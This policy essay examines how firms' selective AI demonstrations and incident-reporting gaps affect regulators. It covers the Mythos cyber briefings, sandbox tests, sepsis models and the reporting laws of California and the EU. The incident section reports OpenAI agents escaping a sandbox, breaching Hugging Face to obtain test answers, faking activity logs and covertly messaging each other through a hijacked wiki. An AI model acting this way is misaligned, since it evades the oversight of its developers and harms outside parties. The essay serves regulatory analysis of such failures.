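The direction of the bias seems to depend on what the firm is selling. A bank that uses a chatbot wants officials to consider the chatbot dependable, so the bank has reason to hide errors. The developer of an advanced model gains when the model appears powerful, and may gain even when that power sounds frightening. The same company can therefore exaggerate what its model can do at its best and play down how often it fails.

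### The Mythos briefings

Financial regulators faced a frightening claim of this kind in April 2026. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not release it to the public. According to City AM's *Andrew Bailey steers push for Anthropic to meet global watchdog over Mythos*, the company said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that the consequences for economies and national security "could be severe".

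Senior US officials responded to the news the same day. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Federal Reserve chair, Jerome Powell, gathered Wall Street leaders at the Treasury to make sure they knew of the risk. Anthropic had already briefed senior federal officials in private, according to *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, a commentary on the legal blog Notice & Comment. The meeting with the banks produced no written record, and the commentary points out that those affected by the warning could not verify its basis.

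A week later Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said in New York that Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open" (Reuters, *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model*, 2026). Finance ministers and central bankers were meeting in Washington at the time. The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026) reports that Mythos dominated their discussions, although until just over a week earlier most policymakers had expected to focus on the conflict in the Middle East. Anthropic's account of its own model probably caused this abrupt change in what they discussed.

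Many of those officials could not examine the model themselves. Anthropic limited access to selected organisations, roughly 40 to 50 of them in May according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is briefing the Financial Stability Board*. Bank supervisors outside the group were pressing for access. Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, and he asked Anthropic to brief its members. In an interview carried by Arizona Digital Free Press, he said that access "hasn't happened yet" and was very important given the risks. Cybersecurity experts mentioned in the same report thought that fears of unrestrained hacking were overstated.

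Britain, however, had an independent check from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73 per cent of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The model also attacked a simulated company network, where a full takeover required 32 steps and would take a human about 20 hours by AISI's estimate. Mythos took over the network in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

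These results support Anthropic's claim that Mythos was a real advance. They did not show that it could defeat a well-protected bank, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Mythos also failed to take over a second network. But the doubters' position soon weakened. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that by mid-May a newer version had taken over the first network in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten.

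On 22 April, a financial industry group convened by the Bank of England said the sector was prepared for developments in advanced AI, according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). The model's developer had stressed the danger, while the institutions exposed to it stressed their readiness. Both had an incentive to say what they did, though neither was necessarily wrong.

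### What British officials did with the evidence

British officials varied in how much they allowed for the limits of the evidence in their public statements. In a joint statement in May, the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury said that current advanced models could already do more in cyber than a skilled practitioner could, faster and at lower cost. They did not mention that the tests had lacked active defenders.

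Bailey (2026) was more careful in a July letter to the chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee, warning that success in a simulation does not by itself show that a model can reliably attack a well-defended target. He drew not only on Anthropic's statements but also on supervisors' contacts with firms, AISI's expertise and a second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. He cited Anthropic's claim that Mythos had found 23,019 "candidate" vulnerabilities in open-source software, a word that leaves open how many were genuine. He also warned that the model's remaining limits might not last, since AI had repeatedly advanced faster than experts expected.

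This is much closer to the correction that Enke's volunteers often failed to make. Bailey still regarded the risk as serious, so Anthropic's choice of what to include in its original account may have made little difference to the Bank's conclusion. To show that this selection misled the Bank, one would need evidence that the Bank would have decided differently with the full evidence. AISI's tests make that less likely, at least for conclusions about the model's abilities.

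The effect on rules was slower than the effect on attention. The joint statement told firms to take active steps, such as fixing vulnerabilities faster, but said it introduced no new expectations. By July the Bank was planning a consultation on managing cyber risk and considering whether some firms should have stronger means of recovering from an attack. If these plans lead to binding rules, Mythos will be only one cause, alongside GPT-5.5 and the Bank's existing work on cyber security.

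### What firms told the FCA

In its September 2026 review, the FCA looked at the same risk from the perspective of companies that might be attacked. It asked firms how they were using, testing and preparing for advanced models that can find software flaws, and summarised their answers so that others could learn from them.

Many of the answers were unflattering. Firms said that AI was finding vulnerabilities faster than they could fix them, and that it had exposed weaknesses in how they controlled access to systems and tracked their dependence on suppliers. This is evidence against the simple theory that companies hide every fault, and it fits poorly with the industry group's confidence in April. However, the FCA named no firms, as with the responses to the Live Testing proposal, so each firm risked little by being candid.

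The review also qualifies some of the claims about the models. Firms reported that a model's value depended less on the model itself than on the tools, controls and experts around it. Without these, a model could produce many findings that were technically possible but hard to verify or act on. Experts sometimes discarded a large share of a model's findings, but the remaining real flaws could still overwhelm the staff who had to fix them. A raw count of candidate vulnerabilities therefore overstates the number of real ones, but it may still be a fair guide to the amount of work ahead.

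The FCA does not say how many firms it consulted or how it chose them, and it uses phrases such as "several firms" instead of numbers. Firms that already test advanced models probably have larger security teams than other firms. If firms that test these models dominated the review, it may understate the difficulties of small and medium-sized firms, its main intended audience. Readers can use the review as a list of problems to look for, but not to estimate how common those problems are.

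### How to measure the effect on regulators

The Mythos case shows that a company's claims can quickly change what officials discuss. It cannot show how much selecting the evidence matters, because nobody knows what the same officials would have thought after seeing a representative set. An experiment could make that comparison.

Researchers would need about 100 completed AI pilots with known outcomes, perhaps from a register of the kind described earlier, and officials from several agencies. They would assign each official at random to one of three groups:

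- One group would read 20 cases that firms had nominated.
- Another would read 20 cases drawn at random from the full 100.
- The remaining group would read the nominated cases with a note stating that firms had chosen them and that 80 others existed.

Every official would then estimate the failure rate across all 100 pilots and choose among several possible rules. Comparing the first two groups would show how selection affects beliefs and preferred rules. Results from the group with the note would show whether a reminder helps officials as it helped Enke's volunteers. If individual estimates had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, about 140 officials per group would give researchers an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point difference between two groups. Recruiting more than 400 officials would be difficult but possible.

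Choosing a rule in an experiment is still much easier than passing one. To measure a demonstration's effect on actual regulation, researchers could work with an agency where more teams want to attend than there are seats. Each team would first write down what it planned to require of firms, and the agency would choose at random which teams attended first. Just before the remaining teams attended, researchers could compare how much each group's plans had changed. They could then check whether any differences appeared in the agency's guidance and inspections.

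Such a trial would have weaknesses, because few agencies have many teams with similar duties, colleagues talk to one another, and a rule may take years to appear. But an agency could adopt part of the method without waiting for researchers. Officials could record their views before and after a demonstration, along with what the firm showed them. Others could then at least see what changed and ask whether the evidence justified it.

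## Failures that firms' demonstrations leave out

An official who remembers that a demonstration leaves out failures can discount the successes, but finding the missing failures is harder, and how hard depends on why they are missing. If a regulator insists, a firm can hand over a bad result it has withheld, but not one it never measured. Some failures also happen at companies the regulator has never heard of.

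### Failures that firms know about

S&P Global (2025) found that the average organisation scrapped 46 per cent of its AI proofs of concept, small trials of whether an idea can work, before putting them into use. The share of companies that abandoned most of their AI projects at this stage had risen from 17 to 42 per cent. At the average rate, a bank that tried 20 ideas would have about 11 left to show a regulator and would probably never mention the other nine.

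Many of those nine would reveal little about harm, because a project that ends before launch has usually hurt no customers. Organisations also stop projects for reasons unrelated to how well they worked. Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026) reports that Britain's technology department closed some internal AI pilots to speed up the replacement of outdated systems. A minister explained the closures in a letter to a parliamentary committee, whereas private companies rarely have to explain such decisions.

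Regulators could often learn about these failures by asking more insistent questions, since the firm knows the answer. "Which AI projects did you stop last year, and why?" is much harder to answer with a success story than "How are you using AI?"

A legal duty to answer regulators also helps, but Cruise still left out of its 2023 crash reports that its car had dragged a pedestrian. On the day it filed the first report, it also gave the federal road safety regulator a video that showed the dragging, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. An official who compared the video with the report would have found the omission. When a firm keeps no such record, or does not share it, the regulator may need an insider to come forward.

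### Failures that nobody has measured

Suppose a lender uses AI to screen 1,000 loan applications and rejects 300 of them, including 200 from people who would have repaid. The lender will eventually learn how many of its 700 borrowers default, and can report that number honestly. But it will never learn which of the 300 rejected applicants would have repaid, so its records won't show the 200 mistakes.

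Rejected applicants can't supply the information about failures that a lender's demonstration leaves out. They know that the lender turned them down, but they may not know that it used AI, and they can't tell whether a better system would have approved them.

People who lose a government benefit can be in the same position. Big Issue's *DWP should never use AI to suspend benefit claims, experts insist* reports that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions used to suspend payments automatically when an AI fraud detector flagged them as suspicious, but later dropped the policy. Claimants would have noticed that the money had stopped, but might not have known why. Dutch officials used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud, then stopped families' payments and accused parents of cheating. Rights for Children's *Public sector ‘AI’ fail* reports that the data were often false and that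 families had no way to know this. These were public bodies, but a customer of a bank or an insurer may know just as little about how it reached a decision.

Sometimes nobody has checked whether an AI system does any good. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* found that researchers had tested the effect on patients' health for only about 0.2 per cent of the AI devices the FDA had cleared for sale. Most devices reach the market through a route called 510(k), which requires the maker to show that a product is substantially equivalent to an existing one. An AI tool may read scans accurately and still not help patients, for example because doctors ignore it or it finds harmless abnormalities that lead to needless treatment. Its maker could answer every question from a regulator truthfully without knowing about either problem.

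The regulator can require firms to produce results instead of asking for them. The lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants its AI would reject and see how many repay. This would cost money, and some of those borrowers would get into debt they could not afford. Outside testers could also submit pairs of applications that differ in one detail, such as the applicant's address, and compare the decisions. That method can expose unequal treatment, but not a mistake that affects everyone equally.

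### Failures that appear in a new setting

Some failures are missing from a demonstration because they have not happened yet. A system may work well where its developer tested it and badly elsewhere. This happened with a widely used model for predicting sepsis, a severe response to infection that damages the organs.

Epic Systems, which supplies software to 56 per cent of US hospitals and health systems, developed a model that predicts sepsis. Researchers grade such models by the chance that a patient who develops sepsis will get a higher risk score than one who does not, so a coin toss would score 50 per cent. Epic reported 76 to 83 per cent for its model, but in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others reported 63 per cent across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

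Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67 per cent). It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which only about 12 per cent involved sepsis, so doctors would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case. Only 183 of the 843 cases it caught involved patients who had not received antibiotics in time, so its alerts seldom gave doctors new information.

Singh explained the gap between the two scores in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had used billing records to decide which patients had sepsis, and dated its onset from when a clinician responded, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model could therefore score well by recognising cases that doctors had already recognised. Singh thought this definition was less meaningful, but did not think Epic's analysis was wrong. If a regulator had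 pressed Epic on the model's accuracy, Epic would probably have repeated the same figure in good faith.

A single outside test, such as the Michigan one, also covers only one setting. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the same model with scores from 47 per cent, worse than a coin toss, to 83 per cent.

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, and outside testing largely supported the company's claims. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) examined 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems and found scores of 82 to 92 per cent, compared with 83 to 86 per cent in Epic's own tests. Each health system had first adjusted the model to its own past patients.

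Even so, the new version's results varied between health systems. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, one would have had to raise an alert at a risk score of 14 and another at 37. At those settings, between 74 and 87 per cent of the patients flagged did not have sepsis. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model.

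Product recalls show how often faults emerge after a device goes on sale. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices cleared by the FDA to its recall records and found 182 recalls involving 60 devices. Of those recalls, 43 per cent came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate earlier research had reported for all 510(k) devices. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation.

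Publicly traded companies made 53 per cent of the devices but accounted for 92 per cent of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that pressure from investors may lead these companies to launch products too soon. But the companies may also have more devices in use, which would give doctors more chances to notice faults.

The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers. However, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* reports similar results from a separate count, with 43 of 903 devices recalled a median of 1.2 years after approval. Only 13 of the 43 had reported studies of their clinical performance. Recall figures also miss some faults, since makers can fix software with updates that they do not label as recalls.

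To find failures of this kind, a regulator needs tests run by people who did not build the system, in the places where customers will use it, and records of what happens afterwards. Questions to the developer are still useful if they cover how it defined success and which patients or customers it left out.

### Failures that arise between firms

An applicant wrongly rejected by one lender can usually try another. Suppose five lenders use unrelated AI models, each of which wrongly rejects 10 per cent of good applicants at random. The chance that all five will reject a given good applicant is one in 100,000. If all five buy the same model and give it the same data, the chance is one in ten. In both cases, every lender would truthfully report an error rate of 10 per cent.

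Many hospitals depend on Epic's sepsis models. Wong and colleagues report that 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, while others had kept the old one. A fault in either version could affect hundreds of hospitals at once, and each might mistake it for a local problem. These figures don't measure whether any such fault has caused harm.

A supplier can also change a model that other companies have built products on. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Britain, runs a sandbox called the AI Airlock. According to its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), firms in the sandbox noted that a product built on another company's general-purpose model can change its behaviour in ways that are hard to trace to a specific update. If one update slightly worsened 50 products,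 each maker might see only a small, unexplained decline.

The regulator has to ask all of those makers which supplier and model they use and what would happen if either failed, then combine the answers. Pressing any one maker harder would achieve little. A voluntary survey is a poor way to collect this data because the firms that ignore it may share a supplier. The Mills Review's warning about shared dependencies gives the FCA a strong reason to collect it.

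### Failures at firms that never apply

A criminal who uses AI to imitate a customer's voice will not apply to join a sandbox, and neither will a company that has never considered whether the rules cover its product. Respectable firms also stay away. In the first round of the AI Airlock, about 77 per cent of applications came from companies with 50 or fewer employees, and only two came from large ones. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) suggests that large organisations may have needed more time for internal approval than the two-week application period allowed.

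Other firms are outside the regulator's remit. Applicants to the Airlock had to intend their product to be a medical device, but many were unsure whether it would count as one. This was the regulatory problem they mentioned most often.

The digital health company Numan explored that boundary in the Airlock's second round, using an AI system for people trying to lose weight. Workshop participants considered a product that combined clinician-reviewed test results, a long-term memory of the user and advice tailored to a medical condition. Each feature was low-risk alone, but together they made a wellness product look like a medical device. A company that added them one at a time might cross the boundary without noticing, and would then see no reason to contact the MHRA. Experts advising the agency also pointed out that when devices in the lowest-risk class enter the market, nobody verifies what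 their makers say they are for.

A regulator cannot question a firm it does not know about. It has to find such firms through complaints, tips from competitors and other authorities, and its own searches of products on sale. Outside testers can buy and test a product without the maker's permission, but someone first has to pick it out of thousands.

### Failures inside AI developers

An AI model may behave dangerously during development, when there are no customers to complain and perhaps no regulator with authority over it. If the developer then abandons the model, no product demonstration will include it.

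The public did not learn that Claude models had hacked real organisations until July 2026, at least three months after the first incident. The victims of these failures were outside the company and might have reported them, but a failure confined to a developer's own computers could stay secret indefinitely.

Pressing the developer for answers would help regulators only if the developer had noticed the failure and had to answer. Otherwise, regulators depend on employees willing to speak and on outside testers whom the company lets in before release.

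### Problems that sandboxes bring out

Supporters of sandboxes argue that firms in them will admit difficulties they would hide from an inspector, because the regulator is offering help instead of looking for breaches. The AI Airlock gives this argument some support.

The MHRA chose seven of 51 applicants for the second round, which ended in March 2026. One was TORTUS AI, whose software listens to medical consultations and drafts the clinician's notes. The product is supposed to document what happened, not to influence diagnosis or treatment. TORTUS measured how often its notes went beyond that purpose:

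1. Software divided each note into short pieces of text and compared them with the transcript of the consultation.
2. If the transcript did not support a piece, a second AI model judged whether it could affect a diagnosis, a prescription or another clinical decision.
3. If at least one piece could, the whole note counted as out of scope.

In one case, the draft note said that a patient had no known exposure to asbestos at work, but the transcript did not support this. A doctor who relied on the note might not have considered a lung disease caused by asbestos.

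TORTUS tested two safeguards, separately and together. One removes unsupported text, and the other blocks instructions from users that would push the software beyond its purpose. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) gives the share of notes that were out of scope:

| Safeguards switched on | Simulated consultations | Real consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56% | 39% |
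| Instruction blocker only | 42% | 30% |
| Text remover only | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |

The text remover worked in both settings. The instruction blocker helped in the simulations, where the testers added manipulative instructions to every consultation. In real use, where clinicians rarely try to manipulate the software, TORTUS found that the blocker had no statistically significant effect. A demonstration based only on the simulations would have made the blocker look much more useful than it was.

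The 20 per cent figure counts every note in which an AI model found at least one doubtful piece of text, so it does not mean that a fifth of the notes were dangerous. Clinicians also have to review each note before saving it, and with both safeguards on, an average of only 1.3 per cent of the text in a note was out of scope. Still, 20 per cent is an awkward figure for a company to publish under its own name, and the firms that spoke candidly to the FCA about AI mostly did so anonymously.

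In the first round, the company Newton's Tree monitored AI tools that read chest X-rays at hospitals in Leeds and Glasgow. Over time, the staff reading the X-rays in Glasgow agreed with the AI more often, while agreement in Leeds stayed about the same. The Glasgow readers may have begun to trust the AI too much. All four were trainees, and some of their sessions were at night, whereas the Leeds readers were mostly experienced and worked office hours. The analysis was unfinished, and with so few readers, one person could have caused the whole trend. The MHRA's summary nevertheless describes the trend more firmly, as a pattern of over-reliance.

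Both companies stood to gain from these findings. Newton's Tree had not made the X-ray tools, and its own product is a dashboard for detecting such problems. TORTUS had already built a safeguard that roughly halved its problem, so it might benefit if regulators expected every competitor to have one. This fits Coglianese and colleagues' argument that a firm may reveal a hazard it can fix more cheaply than its rivals can. The findings may well be right, but a sandbox is probably better at revealing problems that a participant can solve than problems it can't.

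The MHRA also had few ways to check what the firms told it. In the first round it saw neither their technical files nor their test data, because it was exploring gaps in regulation, not approving products. One participant, AutoMedica, asked its medical question-answering system 436 questions and reported no invented answers, compared with 23 from a basic model. The MHRA could not verify that the data were suitable. In the second round it advised on the tests, but the firms ran them and analysed the results.

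Nobody has compared what firms disclosed in the Airlock with what the same firms would have told an inspector. An independent evaluation of the second round found that participants valued the Airlock as a trusted space for open discussion, but they may still have left things out. The Airlock has therefore shown that a sandbox can reveal problems, but not that it reveals more than an inspection would. It was best at revealing failures that nobody had measured or that appeared only in real use, because it gave firms a reason to run tests they might otherwise have put off.

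### Where to look for each kind of failure

Other sources could reveal some of the failures that demonstrations and sandboxes do not. The ratings below are judgements about what each source could reveal if firms obeyed reporting duties and testers got the access they need. Market-wide data means information that every firm in a market must supply, such as the outcomes of its decisions or the names of its AI suppliers.

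There is no good source of information on three kinds of failure. Failures that nobody measures stay unknown until somebody collects new data. Failures at firms that never apply are hard to study because the firms themselves are hard to find. Failures inside AI developers may go unnoticed even by the people who work there.

| Why the failure is missing | Incident reports | Adversarial evaluators | Whistleblowers | Complaints | Market-wide data | Does any source cover it well? |
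|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm knows and stays silent | Partly | Partly | Well | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Nobody has measured it | Poorly | Partly | Poorly | Poorly | Partly | No |
| It appears in a new setting or later | Partly | Well | Poorly | Partly | Well | Yes |
| It arises between firms | Partly | Poorly | Poorly | Poorly | Well | Yes |
| The firm never applies | Poorly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Poorly | No |
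| It happens inside an AI developer | Partly | Partly | Partly | Poorly | Poorly | No |

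## Collecting incident reports

Some of the failures that demonstrations leave out eventually cause harm that someone notices. An incident report documents such an event or a near miss. Regulators can draw on reports that firms must submit by law and on public collections that researchers compile from the news.

### Collections built from news

The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, lets anyone submit a news story or other public account. An editor decides whether it describes harm or near-harm from an AI system, and files all accounts of the same event together. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, launched a monitor in 2023 that automates much of this work. Its software searches news from around the world and separates incidents, in which an AI system caused harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could have.

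No firm can veto an entry in either collection, and readers can trace each entry to its source. A regulator can also learn about failures at companies it has never dealt with. But both collections depend on what journalists choose to cover. The Cruise collision in San Francisco led to many articles, while there may be none about a lender that unknowingly rejects 200 good applicants.

Totals from these collections are hard to interpret. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56 per cent more than the year before. AI may have become more harmful, but more people were also using it and more journalists were writing about it. The collections are more useful as catalogues of what can go wrong. An insurance regulator could read a year's entries and ask the firms it supervises whether they have guarded against each kind of failure.

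### What the law requires firms to report

Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that the United States has no general rule requiring AI companies to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models before it causes concrete harm. Older laws cover some cases. For example, a listed company must disclose a cyber security incident within four business days of deciding that the incident matters to investors.

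California, New York and Illinois have passed reporting laws for developers of the most advanced models, and the European Union's AI Act contains two separate reporting duties. The California deadlines below come from Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, and the Article 73 deadlines come from draft EU guidance as summarized by AI CERTs, a certification company.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Secrecy | Status in December 2026 |
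|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent | Office of Emergency Services | Closed to public records requests | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same definition | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | Confidential | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A "serious incident" involving a high-risk AI system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread infringements or damage to critical infrastructure | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | Officials must protect trade secrets | Little practical effect until December 2027 |
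| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | AI Office | Officials must protect trade secrets | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027 and also requires outside audits from 2028. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, write that it defines a critical safety incident exactly as the other two states do. They also criticise limits in some state laws on sharing what agencies learn about companies' internal use of AI, and warn that an Illinois agency could hold such information but be unable to share it.

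Few firms are likely to file reports under Article 73 soon, because the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems. Article 73 is in a different part of the AI Act from the postponed rules, but it applies only to high-risk systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the EU moved the rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives employment, education and access to essential services as examples of fields with the December 2027 date.

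The three states set a high threshold, since three of the four categories in their shared definition require actual harm. For example, a stolen model counts only if the theft leads to death or injury. An analysis by California's Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) shows that the state's legislators narrowed some categories in this way late in the process, and also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer, but only under certain conditions, which became important in the summer of 2026.

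### One incident from event to regulator

That summer OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, could attack software. It switched off the usual safeguards against hacking and confined the agents to a system with no internet access. Arnold and Llerena describe how the agents exploited an unknown flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

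Somebody has to detect an incident before anyone can report it. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and KQED reports that the attackers had performed more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its own agents were responsible, and later acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity as early as May.

Another incident involving OpenAI was harder to spot. Its agents took over an abandoned German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, partly to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers found the posts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Hugging Face had security staff who could notice an intruder, but an abandoned website has nobody to report one, so similar takeovers may have gone unreported.

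The firm must then decide whether the incident qualifies, and it has an obvious interest in reading the definition narrowly. In California, the relevant category required three things of the Hugging Face breach:

1. The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring.
2. It did so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour.
3. The way it did so showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

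In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the breach arguably met the first two conditions but would struggle to meet the third, since it had injured nobody and done limited financial damage. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold". About two weeks later METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its own investigation. Mission Local says METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which strengthens the case that there was deception. Even with this evidence, the official might have reached the same conclusion because of the third condition. But the state needs a firm's report to judge deception and catastrophe for itself, and the firm has to make those judgements before it files.

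If the firm does file a report in California, it need only give the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved the firm's internal use of a model. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would still want to know about the Hugging Face breach, including how difficult the isolated system was to escape, how long OpenAI took to detect the problem and whether anything similar had happened before. Members of the public can also file reports through the state's portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, but they would rarely know about a model that exists only inside a company.

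OpenAI disclosed the breach to the EU's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) treats the breach as reportable under the Act, but notes that similar incidents in future may not be. The Next Web sees a possible gap in the law, because Article 55 applies once a model is on the market and OpenAI had never released the model mainly responsible. OpenAI has also signed a voluntary EU code that allows five days to report a cyber security breach and fifteen to report serious harm. The wiki takeover doesn't fit easily into either category, since nobody has shown that anything was stolen or damaged, but OpenAI still reported it to the European Commission.

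Once a report arrives, officials have to decide how urgent it is and who should see it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, treats this triage as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. The study presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence so that later rules come neither too early nor too late, and it recommends that California ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One member of the study's writing group has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic, so government and industry are both hiring people who understand these reports.

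Triage is easy now because almost no incidents meet the reporting threshold. A lower threshold could bring in hundreds of reports, many of them about harmless oddities. The office receiving them is better known for handling wildfires and earthquakes, so it would need specialists to pick out the few that matter.

Officials must also be able to check what they receive. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on news stories, insiders' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for stronger rules, but events have supported it on this point, since California investigated and sued OpenAI without needing an incident report. The attorney general opened an investigation after the breach became public and issued a subpoena (CBS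 News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). The state sued in November, alleging that OpenAI's poor security had made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

The AI Office has stronger powers to follow up. Under the amended Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, fine them for misleading answers and examine their models. The Commission had announced no enforcement action over the wiki by the time The Next Web reported the filing.

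The public may never see these incident reports. A policy study that California commissioned suggested transparency under the motto "trust but verify", and Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy* says this could have included a public register of AI incidents like those in aviation and medicine. Legislators chose to keep the reports confidential. CalMatters (2025) reports that the Office of Emergency Services can share them with the governor and legislators, possibly with trade secrets removed, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) says it can also share them with the federal government and other state agencies.

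California's first public summary is not due until 2027, so outsiders cannot tell how many reports the state has received since January 2026, or whether it has received any. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. In Europe, the only known filings from this period are the two from OpenAI. A Commission spokesperson confirmed the report on the wiki but would not say when it arrived, so the public cannot judge whether OpenAI filed it without undue delay, as required.

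### What the number of reports can show

Medical devices have had compulsory reporting for decades, so they give some idea of what AI incident reports may look like once reporting is established. Manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Boris Babic and colleagues found 943 reports in the FDA's database for more than 800 AI devices cleared between 2010 and 2023, but almost all the reports were about a few products.

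Those few products were not necessarily the most dangerous, since wider use may explain some of the difference, as with recalls, and a company that takes complaints seriously will file more reports. A device with no reports may also be unsafe. Babic and colleagues argue that the FDA's system is better suited to equipment that breaks visibly than to software whose accuracy declines as patients or hospital routines change. A nurse can see that a pump has stopped, but if an AI tool begins to miss one tumour in ten instead of one in twenty, each miss looks like an ordinary error and nobody has an obvious reason to report it.

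Crash reports for cars have a similar problem, because a company can look more dangerous simply by being better at finding out about crashes. In 2021 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, ordered companies to report crashes in which an automated driving or driver-assistance system had been running within 30 seconds of the impact. The first published data included 392 crashes with driver-assistance systems, and 273 of them (70 per cent) involved Teslas. Tesla had many such cars on the road, and its cars also sent crash data to the company automatically, whereas other manufacturers often had to wait for a customer to complain.

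The number of reports also depends on the reporting threshold. NHTSA relaxed its order in 2025, so that operators of driverless cars no longer had to report most minor collisions with less than $1,000 of damage. Such a change could reduce the number of reports even if the cars drove the same way as before.

A reporting threshold based on harm also leaves out near-misses, which is the main weakness of the three state laws. Suppose one in every 100 escapes by AI agents injures somebody. A regulator that hears only about injuries would miss 99 escapes, on average, before it learned of one, and it could have learned from each of those 99 how agents get out.

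Even a complete count of incidents doesn't show how often they happen for a given amount of use, so regulators could collect usage figures alongside the reports, as they already do in some industries with miles driven or flights flown.

### Waymo's crash record and the freeway ban

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes how many miles its cars have driven. In November 2026 Fortune reported the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance.

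This is far stronger evidence than a smooth demonstration ride. It covers all of Waymo's driverless miles in the period, and compulsory reporting makes crashes harder to leave out. The human side of the comparison is weaker. Many people never tell the police about minor crashes, so analysts have to estimate how many are missing. They must also choose which drivers and roads are comparable. Waymo made those choices itself. They could shift the 82 per cent figure somewhat, but they seem unlikely to account for the whole difference.

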